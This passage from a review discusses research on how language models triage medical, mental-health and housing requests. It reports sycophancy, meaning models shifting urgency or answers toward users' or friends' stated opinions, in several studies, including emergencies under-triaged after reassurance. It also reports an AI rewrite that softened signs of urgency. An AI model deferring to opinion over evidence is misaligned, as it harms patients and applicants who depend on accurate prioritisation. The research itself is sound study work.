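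A model may recognise that a writer exaggerates without allowing for it when judging urgency. In the earlier "worst pain ever" example, the chance of serious illness was 77% for a plain reporter and 14% for someone who exaggerates. If a model puts the chance that the writer exaggerates at 80%, it should put the chance of serious illness at about 27% (0.2 × 77% + 0.8 × 14%). But it might correctly give 80% when asked about the writer and still give 77% when asked about the illness, because nothing forces it to use the first estimate in the second. A developer who tests only whether a model can identify an anxious patient would therefore learn little about how it ranks that patient.

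Even when patients gave accurate accounts, the models identified emergencies well but raised 54% to 95% of urgent cases to emergency. Smaller models tended to raise observation cases to urgent, while larger ones tended to lower them to routine. Taking part in the conversation, rather than reading the same facts, lowered the probability of the correct level by 0.05 to 0.17 in five of the seven models. The two largest showed no clear change.

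*BayesBench* includes a social-judgment task based on 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. A simulated poster told the story neutrally, with self-blame, or defensively. The style did not significantly affect the models' final verdicts, but it did change their replies. When posters blamed themselves, the models argued against that blame in 6% to 20% of turns, compared with at most 5% for the other styles. One small model assured someone who regretted texting late at night that they had done nothing wrong.

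In triage, two patients might receive the same urgency score, but the self-critical one might also receive reassurance that discourages them from writing again. An audit that checked only the scores would miss this.

### How models rate distress

In mental health, emotion is often what is being assessed, and models disagree with people about how much of it a message contains. For *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026) collected 9,587 judgments from 321 people on 1,198 Reddit posts from forums for men, women, non-binary people, veterans, mothers and fathers. Raters marked each post as showing no distress, mild distress, or moderate or greater distress. Members of the relevant group, who knew which forum a post came from, supplied the reference labels. Outsiders rated the same posts without knowing the source.

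The table shows how often each rater placed the author's distress above or below the group's own judgment.

| Rater | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|
| Human outsiders | 18% | 19% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 42% | 4% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 33% | 7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 23% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.5% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 18.6% | 19.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 9.6% | 33.7% |

The open models rated posts too high far more often than too low. Human outsiders erred about equally in both directions, so a lack of inside knowledge cannot explain this. It is partly due to the selection of posts, because Aquilina and colleagues chose most of them for signs of distress. The open models still erred upwards on 240 randomly picked posts, but less often.

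GPT-5's errors look balanced overall because it tended to overrate posts with little or no distress and underrated 39% of those with moderate or greater distress. More reasoning raised the second figure to 47%. In a queue, errors like these would bring the mildest and the most serious cases closer together. Claude Opus 4 would mostly under-triage, so a clinic that switched to it from Gemini could go from over-triage to under-triage without changing its instructions.

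The researchers examined the written reasoning of two open models to see how the overestimates arose. The models often matched an emotionally charged phrase to a severity level regardless of the rest of the post. They also inferred that people were struggling to function when the posts contained no sign of it. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory.

Telling the open models which community a post came from, and asking them to adopt its perspective, reduced overestimates but made underestimates more common. In the men's forum, overestimates fell from 27% to 24% of ratings, while underestimates rose from 12% to 18%. In the women's forum, underestimates rose from 8% to 17%.

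Members of the public gave these distress ratings, and a clinician might rank the same people differently. Aquilina and colleagues cite a study closer to triage. Settanni and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to rank Reddit posts by the urgency of the author's distress. The models' rankings correlated strongly with clinicians' assessments, but the models again tended to overestimate severity.

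### When emotion is evidence

Researchers can reasonably treat added anxiety as an irrelevant change to a message about an aching arm, but in a message about panic attacks it changes what the person needs. Hopelessness or constant fear is part of the person's situation, as a fever would be, and a model that ignored it as tone would miss the main symptom.

*Please Reach Out* (Benson, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 840 messages adapted from two standard questionnaires. The messages covered 42 symptoms of depression and anxiety, each at four levels of severity. Someone at the second level might write, "I feel on edge sometimes but I can usually work past it," while someone at the top level always feels on edge. Guidelines for mental health first aid, which trains members of the public to support people in distress, advise professional help when symptoms last a long time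 or interfere with daily life, so referrals should rise with severity.

Referrals rose sharply between no symptom and a mild one, but the models differed widely in how they responded to greater severity. A model that refers nearly everyone who mentions a symptom is cautious, but its referrals are little help in deciding who should be seen first. Emotional symptoms such as sadness led to more referrals to mental health professionals and helplines, while physical ones such as insomnia led to more referrals to general healthcare. Someone who describes depression mainly as bad sleep might therefore be referred to a different service from someone who writes about despair.

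Distress may also change what information a person receives. In *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation*, Star, Aquilina and Lin (2026) gave two small open models people's stories one fragment at a time, and estimated the user's distress as represented in each model's internal activity. As that estimate rose, both models offered fewer facts and explanations. Offering less information could be tactful, but it might leave a frightened person worse off if they need to know which symptoms are dangerous.

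Emotion matters in physical illness too. Severe pain is one of the grounds for ESI level 2, so the word "really" in "really hurts" can be clinically relevant. Fear is weaker evidence, useful only to the extent that people with serious conditions are more likely to express it than people with minor ones. Suppose that one in ten people who write about a complaint has something serious, and that 60% of serious cases and 40% of minor ones sound alarmed. The chance of serious illness is then 14% if the message sounds alarmed and 7% if it sounds calm. That makes alarm some evidence of serious illness, but it would rarely justify ignoring the calm message.

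Even that small reduction is a mistake for someone who never sounds alarmed. Their calm is not evidence either way, so the chance stays at 10%. Aquilina and colleagues review research suggesting that such people are more common in some groups than others. Veterans often value toughness and self-reliance, some mothers hide their struggles for fear of judgment, and fathers with depression may describe being unable to cope rather than feeling sad.

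The study's data suggest that outsiders can miss understated distress. In the random sample of posts from the fathers' forum, the odds of seeing distress were about seven times as high for other fathers as for outsiders. This estimate is very imprecise because it rests on 40 posts (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 22). With veterans' posts, however, outsiders judged that the writer was seeking support in 86% of cases and veterans in 63%, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons. A reader who assumed that every reserved writer was hiding distress would therefore also make mistakes.

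There is little evidence on how models triage people who understate physical symptoms. *BayesBench* includes patients who play down their symptoms but uses old models, and the hedges in *Sense and Sensitivity* make patients sound unsure rather than stoical. The closest case is perhaps the cancer patient who mentioned "some" difficulty in swallowing, where four of the five models advised neither a visit nor a test.

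## Persuasion, sycophancy and requests written by AI

People who ask for help often say how urgent they think their problem is. One patient writes that it's probably nothing, and another insists on an appointment today. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with what a user says or seems to want, beyond what the evidence warrants. A sycophantic triage model would adopt the writer's estimate of urgency, so insistent people would move up the queue and people who play down their illness would move down.

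### How training can reward agreement

Developers usually train chatbots partly on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to pick answers that agree with the user, the chatbot learns to agree.

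In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants, all long since replaced, and found that a user who suggested a wrong answer could lower the assistants' accuracy by up to 27%. They also analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from a public set of human preferences. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people had chosen, although people also favoured truthful answers.

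Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this kind of training makes agreement more common. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In an idealised version of the training, the probability of answer y to prompt x becomes

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y))

where π₀ is the model before training, r is the reward and β is the strength of the training. Suppose that a patient wrongly believes their chest pain is indigestion, and that the untrained model agrees 20% of the time and corrects them 80% of the time. If every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correction, agreement rises to 40% at β = 1 and 65% at β = 2. If agreeing answers score one point less, agreement falls to 3% at β = 2.

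The effect is largest when the model is undecided, and a model that is confident in its own assessment becomes only slightly more sycophantic. With the same one-point advantage and β = 1, agreement rises from 50% to 73% if the model was undecided, but only from 1% to 3% if it was confident in disagreeing.

The researchers tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user had stated a wrong belief. For each question, they scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set of candidates made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. The same training can therefore increase sycophancy on some topics and reduce it on others.

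*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that human preferences explain only part of sycophancy. It distinguishes appropriate agreement, such as confirming a correct claim, from inappropriate agreement. In three sets of human preference data, people chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right.

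The researchers, who work at Meta, also examined two other possible sources of sycophancy. Developers increasingly use a model instead of people to grade answers, and a grader instructed to reward qualities such as empathy or supportiveness may also reward agreement. Training a small Llama model with such instructions produced about 3 points more inappropriate agreement than training it with instructions that downplayed those qualities. The researchers had deliberately picked qualities likely to have this effect.

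The other source was personal information. When the researchers put a profile of the user directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 points on average across 14 models. A clinic that gives a model the patient's background with each message might see a similar effect, although the study measured agreement, not urgency.

### When the writer's opinion is evidence

A patient's own estimate of urgency deserves some weight, because patients know how today's pain compares with last week's and may notice a change that they can't describe. Suppose that the symptoms in a message imply a 20% chance of serious illness, and that seriously ill people are twice as likely as others to add "I think this is an emergency". By Bayes' rule, a model should raise its estimate to 33% when a message includes that sentence. Raising it to 70% would give the patient's opinion too much weight.

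Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, developed a way to separate the two without knowing the right answer. They asked models for the probability of an outcome under three conditions. The prompt contained the evidence alone, the evidence plus a named third person's belief that the outcome would occur, or the evidence plus the same belief in the user's own voice. The third person's opinion acts as a control, so the sycophantic part is the additional shift when the opinion becomes the user's:

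user effect = log [p_user / (1 − p_user)] − log [p_third / (1 − p_third)]

The tasks were to predict how conversations would end and to judge whether actions were moral or culturally acceptable. In the main version of the test, the user effect was 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.08 for GPT-4o mini and 0.62 for a small Llama 3.2 model. If the probability were 50% after the third person's opinion, these effects would raise it to about 52% for the first two models and 65% for the Llama model.

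GPT-4o mini's total shift was 0.40, but most of it appeared when anyone expressed the opinion, even a third person. Without that control, the test would have made the model look about five times as sycophantic.

Atwell and colleagues also checked whether the models' probabilities were consistent with one another. They asked each model how likely the outcome X was before the evidence E, and how likely the evidence was if the outcome did or did not occur. They then calculated what the model should have concluded:

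P*(X | E) = P(E | X) P(X) / [P(E | X) P(X) + P(E | not X) (1 − P(X))]

Suppose a model estimates that a patient has a 10% chance of serious illness, and that a symptom occurs in 60% of serious cases and 20% of minor ones. If the patient has the symptom, the model should raise its estimate to 25%. If it does, but gives 45% when the patient sounds certain the illness is serious, sycophancy has created an error of 20 points. If it had wrongly concluded 15%, a sycophantic shift of 10 points would bring it to the right answer for the wrong reason. The study found that the user's opinion generally increased the error where models had overreacted to the evidence and reduced it where they had underreacted.

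This method would need adjusting for triage. It treats a user's opinion as worth no more than a third person's, which is reasonable when both are guessing how a conversation will end. But a patient can feel pain that a friend can't, so the patient's view may deserve some extra weight. To set that weight, a clinic would need to know how often patients with serious and minor conditions make such statements.

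### The ChatGPT Health study

The best-known test of how outside opinions affect triage is *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on January 7, 2026, and the researchers tested it from January 9 to 11. ChatGPT Health ran on a version of GPT-5 mini.

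They wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in one version with only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as test results. They then presented each of these 60 vignettes in 16 ways, for a total of 960 responses. The 16 conditions combined four details that could each take two values:

- whether the patient reported someone else's opinion, such as a friend's view that "it's nothing serious";
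- whether the patient mentioned a barrier to care, such as a lack of transport;
- whether the patient was Black or White;
- whether the patient was a man or a woman.

The chatbot had to choose one of four urgency levels: monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department. Three physicians set the reference labels. They assigned a single level to half of the vignettes (the clear cases) and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the other half (the borderline cases).

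The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* gives the results of all eight planned tests. For clear cases, the researchers measured under-triage of patients who needed a doctor within 48 hours. For borderline cases, they measured how often the recommendation changed from its baseline, in either direction.

| Detail | Under-triage, clear cases: without | With | Changed advice, borderline cases: without | With |
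|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else's opinion | 17.9% | 13.4% | 3.3% | 13.3% |
| Barrier to care | 17.0% | 14.3% | 7.1% | 9.6% |
| Patient is Black | 14.3% | 17.0% | 9.6% | 7.1% |
| Patient is a woman | 14.3% | 17.0% | 7.5% | 9.2% |

Only the effect of other people's opinions in borderline cases was statistically significant. The advice changed in 8 of 240 responses without an added opinion and in 32 of 240 with one. Dividing the number of responses that changed by the number that didn't gives odds of 8/232 (0.034) and 32/208 (0.154). The ratio of these odds is 4.5, but the study reports an odds ratio of 11.7.

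The published odds ratio of 11.7 is higher than the one calculated from the totals because it comes from a statistical model that compares responses to the same scenario. Such a model gives a larger odds ratio when scenarios differ widely in how easily the advice changes. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.7 to 36.6. A change was four times as likely (13.3% against 3.3%), not 11.7 times.

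The added opinions included false alarm as well as false reassurance, so the odds ratio does not isolate the effect of reassurance, although the study's abstract links the effect to family or friends who minimised symptoms. The abstract also reports that most changes were towards less urgent care, but this was true of only 21 of the 40. Of the 32 changes that followed an added opinion, 30 stayed within the range that the physicians accepted.

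Ramaswamy and colleagues suggested to reviewers that opinions mattered only in borderline cases because the model was uncertain there, while clear cases gave it a strong clinical signal. This fits the earlier point that training for agreement has the most effect when a model is uncertain. It also means outside opinions could matter most near a clinic's cut-off.

The lack of significant effects for race, gender and barriers to care is only weak evidence that these factors have no effect. The data are compatible with under-triage anywhere from 8 points lower to 14 points higher for Black patients than for White patients.

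A detail that did not change the patient's need could also change the chatbot's response. For a patient with suicidal thoughts, the chatbot displayed a crisis helpline banner in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal test results. Across seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, each in two versions, the banner appeared for only four of the 14 vignettes.

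The most widely reported finding was that the chatbot under-triaged 52% of emergencies. That figure comes from four vignettes about two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a further test, the chatbot sent every patient with a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis or a tear in the aorta to the emergency department.

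Pulse's *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds* reports OpenAI's objection that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. This is partly fair, because the prompt told the chatbot to pick a triage level even if it would normally ask questions first. OpenAI also objected, according to Pulse, that the model is continuously updated, which is a reason to repeat the test. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) says the team plans to evaluate updated versions.

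### A retest with other models

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) repeated parts of the study with other models but did not test ChatGPT Health itself.

One experiment tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 on the symptoms-only versions of the two emergencies, using all 16 combinations of details. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. For diabetic ketoacidosis, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it in all eight responses when the prompt left out someone else's opinion, but in only one of eight when the prompt included it. For asthma, it did so in five of eight responses without the opinion and two of eight with it.

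These are some of the largest effects of framing in any triage test, and they occurred in clear emergencies, where the original study found no significant effect. They come from two scenarios, with one response to each combination, but they show that a result for one model may not hold for another, even with identical prompts.

The larger experiment varied the form of the question and the answer. Six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, assessed all 60 vignettes without the added details, in both the original structured wording and a version rewritten to sound like a patient's message. The models either chose one of the four levels or answered in ordinary prose. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 then sorted the prose answers into the same levels.

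| Wording | Form of answer | Correct, all vignettes | Under-triage, four emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four levels | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Prose | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | One of four levels | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient-style | Prose | 78.7% | 50.0% |

The apparent failure rate on emergencies therefore ranged from 17% to 50% depending on format. Every prose answer counted as under-triage still placed the patient in the 24-to-48-hour category, and the models typically told these patients to seek care the same day. Many also told them to go to the emergency department if a measurement was high or a symptom returned. A patient who follows such advice may be fine, but a program that sorts the prose into levels would put the message in a slower queue.

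Fraile Navarro and colleagues argued in an earlier version of the paper that natural conversation restores the models' performance, but withdrew that general claim after the larger experiment. They also caution that the models gave a new answer in each format, so the comparison cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored.

### Claimed authority, self-diagnosis, threats and moral appeals

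Writers can also make their requests sound more urgent by citing a professional, offering their own diagnosis, threatening to complain or appealing to the reader's conscience. Most of the relevant experiments measured whether a model agreed with someone, and only a few measured how it triaged requests.

| Study | Influence on the model | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | Other people's opinions | Triage level |
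| Fraile Navarro and colleagues | Other people's opinions | Triage level |
| Samanta and colleagues | A diagnosis found online | Triage level |
| Sharma and colleagues | The user's views and challenges | Agreement and accuracy |
| Atwell and colleagues | The user's belief | Probability of an outcome |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Emotional pressure, authority, hostility and other tactics | Inappropriate agreement |

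The best evidence on claimed authority also comes from a test of whether models agree with a claim. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave multiple-choice questions to Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna. They used questions that a model could answer correctly, then added a claim supporting a wrong answer and varied the claim's source.

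All four models sometimes switched to the wrong answer. They were more likely to follow the user than to follow a neutral third party, as Atwell and colleagues had found with other models. But an expert or a reference work influenced them far more than the user's belief did. The official result of a lookup tool was particularly persuasive, and it swayed most models almost as easily when the user only reported that result.

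If triage models behave the same way, "the pharmacist says I need to be seen today" would carry more weight than "I need to be seen today", although the model could verify neither. The extra weight would sometimes be justified, because a pharmacist may have examined the patient, but it would also favour people who know a health professional or are willing to lie about having consulted one.

Sycophancy may not be weaker in triage just because the patient often never sees the score. In the same experiment, the researchers told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief had a similar effect in both conditions. This suggests that the effect came mainly from the models giving too much weight to the user's claim, rather than from trying to please the user.

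Making a model less open to unsupported claims may also make it less open to good ones. In a further test, half of the suggested answers were right. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the source was described as trustworthy, Opus 5 still adopted only 27% of suggestions, while Sonnet 5 adopted 98%. In triage, a model that behaved as Opus 5 did in this test might resist a friend's false reassurance but also discount a nurse's correct warning.

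A patient's self-diagnosis may raise a request's priority ("I think it's a heart attack") or lower it ("it's just a panic attack"). In both cases, the safest response is to ask about the symptoms behind the diagnosis.

Threats and moral appeals usually carry no information about the illness. If people with minor and serious conditions are equally likely to threaten a complaint, then by Bayes' rule a threat doesn't change the probability of serious illness, and raising a request's priority because of it would reward the threat.

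It is unclear whether models reward threats. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote test messages that used emotional pressure, flattery, hostility and other tactics, but the tactics overlapped. Two models checked a sample of the messages, and both identified the intended tactic as dominant in only 23%. The study therefore provides little evidence about threats in particular. To isolate their effect, a triage experiment would have to add one threat to an otherwise identical request.

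### When AI writes the request

Anyone with a chatbot can now have it write or improve a request for help. Someone who speaks little English could describe their symptoms in their own language and send a fluent English message, and someone angry could have the chatbot remove threats from their message. If a triage system responds to how well a request is written, this help could change who gets priority.

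The retest by Fraile Navarro and colleagues provides some indirect evidence, because a language model wrote the patient-style versions, under instructions to change the style without adding or removing facts. A physician reviewed the 60 rewrites and found that eight had changed the urgency or the content. Four softened signs of urgency, two weakened the link in time between symptoms and test results, one added a statement that the patient had no laboratory results, and one made a relative the narrator.

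There was only one reviewer, and the model was making structured text sound more natural, which is almost the reverse of what most people would ask for. Still, an AI rewrite may change a request in ways its writer doesn't notice. Someone who uses a chatbot because their English is limited may be the least able to spot that "unbearable" has become "quite uncomfortable".

After the researchers replaced the faulty rewrites, neither wording had a consistent advantage. Models did slightly better on the patient-style messages than on the originals when they had to choose a level, and slightly worse when they answered in prose. On the four emergencies, they did better with the structured originals in both formats, but the sample is too small to show that a structured request gets more urgent care.

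The case for AI help is that it could make articulacy matter less, because spelling, grammar and organisation would no longer depend on schooling or first language. Whether this happens depends on who uses the help. Suppose a clinic receives 100 equally urgent requests, 60 of them fluent and 40 less fluent, and can see 70 people today. If its model ranks every fluent request above every less fluent one and otherwise chooses at random, all 60 fluent writers get an appointment, along with 10 of the other 40 (25%).

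If 20 of the less fluent writers use AI and become indistinguishable from the fluent ones, there are 80 fluent requests for 70 places, so each has an 88% chance. The AI users' chance rises from 25% to 88%. The gap between the two original groups narrows, but the 20 less fluent writers without AI go from a 25% chance to none. If all 40 used AI, everyone would have the same 70% chance. If only the fluent writers used it, nothing would change in this example, but their lead could grow in a system with finer scores.

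A second objection is that AI help could remove useful information from the way people write. If a chatbot makes everyone's messages sound alike, the clinic can no longer tell someone who describes symptoms plainly from someone who exaggerates. In the earlier "worst pain ever" example, it would have to estimate a 21% chance of serious illness for both. The loss could be worse for a patient who is confused or having a stroke, since a chatbot might hide a symptom by turning scrambled sentences into clear ones.

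Strong words could also become less informative. Suppose one in ten patients who write to a clinic has a serious illness, and 60% of them call their pain "severe", compared with 10% of the others. A patient who uses the word then has a 40% chance of being seriously ill. If chatbots add it to messages so often that it appears in 80% of serious cases and 50% of minor ones, that chance falls to 15%. A clinic that doesn't adjust will over-triage many minor cases, while one that does will give less weight to a patient who wrote "severe" without help and meant it.

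Polishing a message also doesn't supply facts the writer left out. A chatbot could turn the earlier message "I have had a headache since yesterday" into an elegant paragraph that still doesn't mention that the pain peaked within seconds. The polished version might even be riskier than the original, because a reader may assume that such a careful writer would have mentioned a sudden onset.

A chatbot could help more by asking the patient questions before it writes the request. If it asked how quickly the pain reached its worst, the request could give the clinic the fact it needed. The chatbot would then be doing part of the triage interview, with the same risk as the clinic's own system of skipping the important question.

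A clinic can check the facts that determine urgency through a follow-up question or a call, which works the same way whoever wrote the message. Giving requests lower priority because they look AI-written would penalise people who used a chatbot to translate or to cope with a disability, and would make priority depend on style again.

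## Requests for housing and other public services

Hospitals can compare a triage decision with a clinical standard such as the Emergency Severity Index, or with what later happened to the patient. Housing offices have no equivalent check, and two officers who agree on every fact about two homeless families may still disagree about which family should get the only available flat.

### A score for vulnerability

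Many American communities have ranked homeless people with a questionnaire called the Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT). *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, 2025) describes how Los Angeles used it. People answered 35 questions about their housing history, risks, daily life and health, and received a score from 0 to 17. Those who scored 8 or more joined a queue for permanent supportive housing (affordable homes with services such as a case manager), with the highest scores first.

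The score was never the only factor in who got housing. Some buildings take only veterans or people over a certain age, and caseworkers can ask for an exception. The Markup's *L.A.’s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing Gives Black and Latino People* (2023) gives the example of an exception for a terminally ill cancer patient who might have scored low because they had not been homeless for long. Caseworkers can also influence the score. A woman who matched people to homes told The Markup that some case managers were notorious for having a 17 for everyone on their caseload.

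The Markup analysed more than 130,000 surveys from the Los Angeles area and found that, year after year, White people were placed in the high-priority group more often than Black people. In 2021, 39% of White adults aged 25 and over were in this group, compared with 35% of Latino and 33% of Black adults. Among younger adults, who took a different version of the survey, the figures were 67%, 56% and 46%.

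These gaps do not show how much need the survey missed, because nobody has an independent measure of each person's need. Lower scores did not always mean less housing. According to a 2018 report by the city and county's homelessness agency, Black people made up a slightly larger share of the people in its permanent housing programmes than of the homeless population.

One possible explanation for the gap resembles the omission effect. Dennis Culhane, a professor of social policy, told The Markup that Black people are more hesitant to describe their history with doctors or the police. Chantel Jones, a Black woman living in a shelter, scored too low for housing when a case manager first surveyed her. A couple of years later, she discussed her drinking and mental health with a case manager she trusted more, scored higher and eventually got a flat. Her circumstances may have changed in the meantime,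 but the score could reflect only what she chose to disclose.

Los Angeles has since revised the questionnaire. Johnston and colleagues report that the score now helps determine who is eligible but no longer sets the order of the queue.

### Most vulnerable or most likely to benefit

The most vulnerable person would not always benefit most from help. Suppose a programme that combines housing with long-term support has one free place. Household A has an 80% chance of becoming homeless again without the place and a 70% chance with it. For household B, the chances are 50% and 20%. A is more vulnerable, but the place would lower B's risk by 30 percentage points and A's by only 10. According to *Can LLMs Rank?*, policies often require caseworkers to put the most vulnerable first, while the outcomes used to evaluate those caseworkers favour whoever would benefit most.

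*Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models, including GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B (all now old), on ten pairs of households based on records from St. Louis. For each pair, the model had to choose which household should get transitional housing, a scarce long-term programme. An earlier study had asked 458 members of the public about the same pairs. The paper called choosing the household at higher risk of returning to homelessness "vulnerability-oriented" and choosing the lower-risk one "outcome-oriented". The second label is imprecise, since a household at lower risk would not necessarily benefit more.

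When given only facts such as income, disability and family size, the models did not consistently favour higher-risk or lower-risk households. Each usually repeated its answer when asked about the same pair again, but its preference varied from pair to pair, much as it had among the members of the public. When given only the risk predictions, each model became consistent across pairs. Seven favoured the lower-risk household, while GPT-3.5 Turbo nearly always favoured the higher-risk one. A housing office that replaced one model with another could therefore unintentionally reverse its policy.

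### Ranking the same households twice

Pokharel and colleagues also had models rank 1,584 real households from their questionnaire answers. To keep the answers confidential, they used two small models that could run on their own computers, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. Each model compared about 40% of the possible pairs, and an algorithm combined the results into a ranking. They then repeated the whole process. The table shows Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and -1 for reversed ones.

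| Group | Llama, run 1 against run 2 | DeepSeek, run 1 against run 2 | Llama against VI-SPDAT (two runs) | DeepSeek against VI-SPDAT (two runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 325 single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 | -0.18, -0.19 | 0.12, 0.07 |
| 698 families | 0.13 | 0.28 | -0.07, -0.20 | 0.22, 0.17 |
| 561 young people | 0.20 | 0.03 | -0.15, -0.16 | 0.06, 0.04 |

A household's place in the queue would have depended heavily on which run the office used. The researchers report that the two models also disagreed with each other, and that neither agreed much with a second score St. Louis uses to measure medical frailty.

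Some of the disagreement with the VI-SPDAT may come from the prompt. The task was to choose which household to prioritise for transitional housing, not which was more vulnerable, so a model could reasonably have picked the household more likely to benefit.

The models were no better at predicting what caseworkers did. The researchers estimated how often each ranking would place a household that received intensive help above one that did not. Guessing would do so 50% of the time. For single adults, the figure was about 69% for the VI-SPDAT, 62% for Llama and 52% for DeepSeek. For families and young people, no ranking exceeded 57%. The VI-SPDAT had an advantage in this comparison because caseworkers were supposed to take such scores into account.

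Missing answers had inconsistent effects. In Llama's rankings of single adults, a blank answer about where the person was living was among the five strongest influences in both runs, but it raised the person's priority in one run and lowered it in the other.

### Circular judgments and changing ranks

*Can LLMs Rank?*, a 2026 study by the same team, distinguishes two ways a ranking can be unreliable. Suppose a model compares three applicants two at a time and puts Ana above Ben, Ben above Cal, and Cal above Ana. No queue can fit all three judgments, so any ranking method has to overrule at least one, and the choice of which is arbitrary.

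Such a loop is a circular triad. The coefficient of consistency, ζ (zeta), measures how common these loops are:

ζ = 1 − (number of circular triads) / (largest possible number)

With three applicants, there can be at most one circular group of three, so ζ is 0 if the group is circular and 1 if it isn't. With 30 applicants, there are 4,060 groups of three, of which at most 1,120 can be circular. For large numbers of applicants, ζ is roughly 1 − 4r, where r is the share of groups of three that are circular. Someone who tossed a coin for every comparison would make about a quarter of these groups circular and score close to 0.

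Kendall's tau, τ, compares two rankings of the same people:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / (all pairs)

If the model ranks the applicants Ana, Ben, Cal on Monday and Ana, Cal, Ben on Tuesday, two of the three pairs keep their order and one reverses. Tau is then (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33, even if the comparisons on each day contained no loop. A model can also produce the same loop and the same queue every day, which gives a tau of 1.

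The researchers tested three small models on the St. Louis households and on 500 emergency patients from a Boston hospital.

| Group | DeepSeek-R1-8B: ζ | τ | Llama-3-8B: ζ | τ | Qwen2.5-7B: ζ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.84 to 0.93 | above 0.90 |
| Families | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Young people | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
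| Emergency patients | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

(The ranges for Qwen on single adults follow from the paper's ordering of the three models.)

Llama had the fewest circular sets of three (A above B, B above C, but C above A) in every group. Qwen's rankings changed least between runs, although its lead was negligible for young people and emergency patients. Across the table, about 2% to 5% of sets of three were circular, and two runs put roughly 93% to 97% of pairs in the same order.

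Llama-3-8B ranked households far more consistently in the 2026 study than in the 2025 study, although both used the same households and compared the same share of pairs. The Spearman correlation between its two runs was 0.13 to 0.25 in 2025. In 2026 the tau between runs was 0.88 to 0.92, even though tau is usually lower than Spearman. The newer prompt defined vulnerability, allowed ties and asked for a short reason, and the researchers found that asking for a reason made the answers more consistent. The inconsistent rankings of 2025 are therefore weak evidence about what a carefully built system would do. The 2026 study did not check whether the more stable rankings matched the VI-SPDAT or caseworkers' decisions.

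More comparisons make a ranking more stable because each person's place rests on more judgments, but they do not make the judgments less circular. As a quick check before ranking everyone, the researchers suggest comparing every pair in a sample of about 30 people (435 comparisons) and calculating ζ.

An unfair judge can score perfectly on both measures. If a model always ranks Ana above Ben and Ben above Cal because Ana spells best and Cal worst, its rankings contain no loops and never change, so ζ and τ both equal 1. The researchers acknowledge that their measures cannot detect a bias that a judge applies consistently. Comparing people side by side may also increase such a bias, as Kondapally and colleagues found for dialect.

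### The same complaint in 36 styles

The St. Louis studies show how unstable a ranking can be, but they do not test the effect of wording, because the models were given answers to set questions rather than applicants' own sentences. The best evidence on wording outside medicine comes from complaints about financial companies.

In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each rewrite 1,000 complaints from a US government database in 36 styles. The styles imitated people of different ages, places, education levels and social status, and both models were told to keep every fact. Each model then decided, for its own rewrites, whether the company should do nothing, take a step such as correcting its records, or pay money. A third model, Jev, judged both sets of rewrites, giving a probability for each option.

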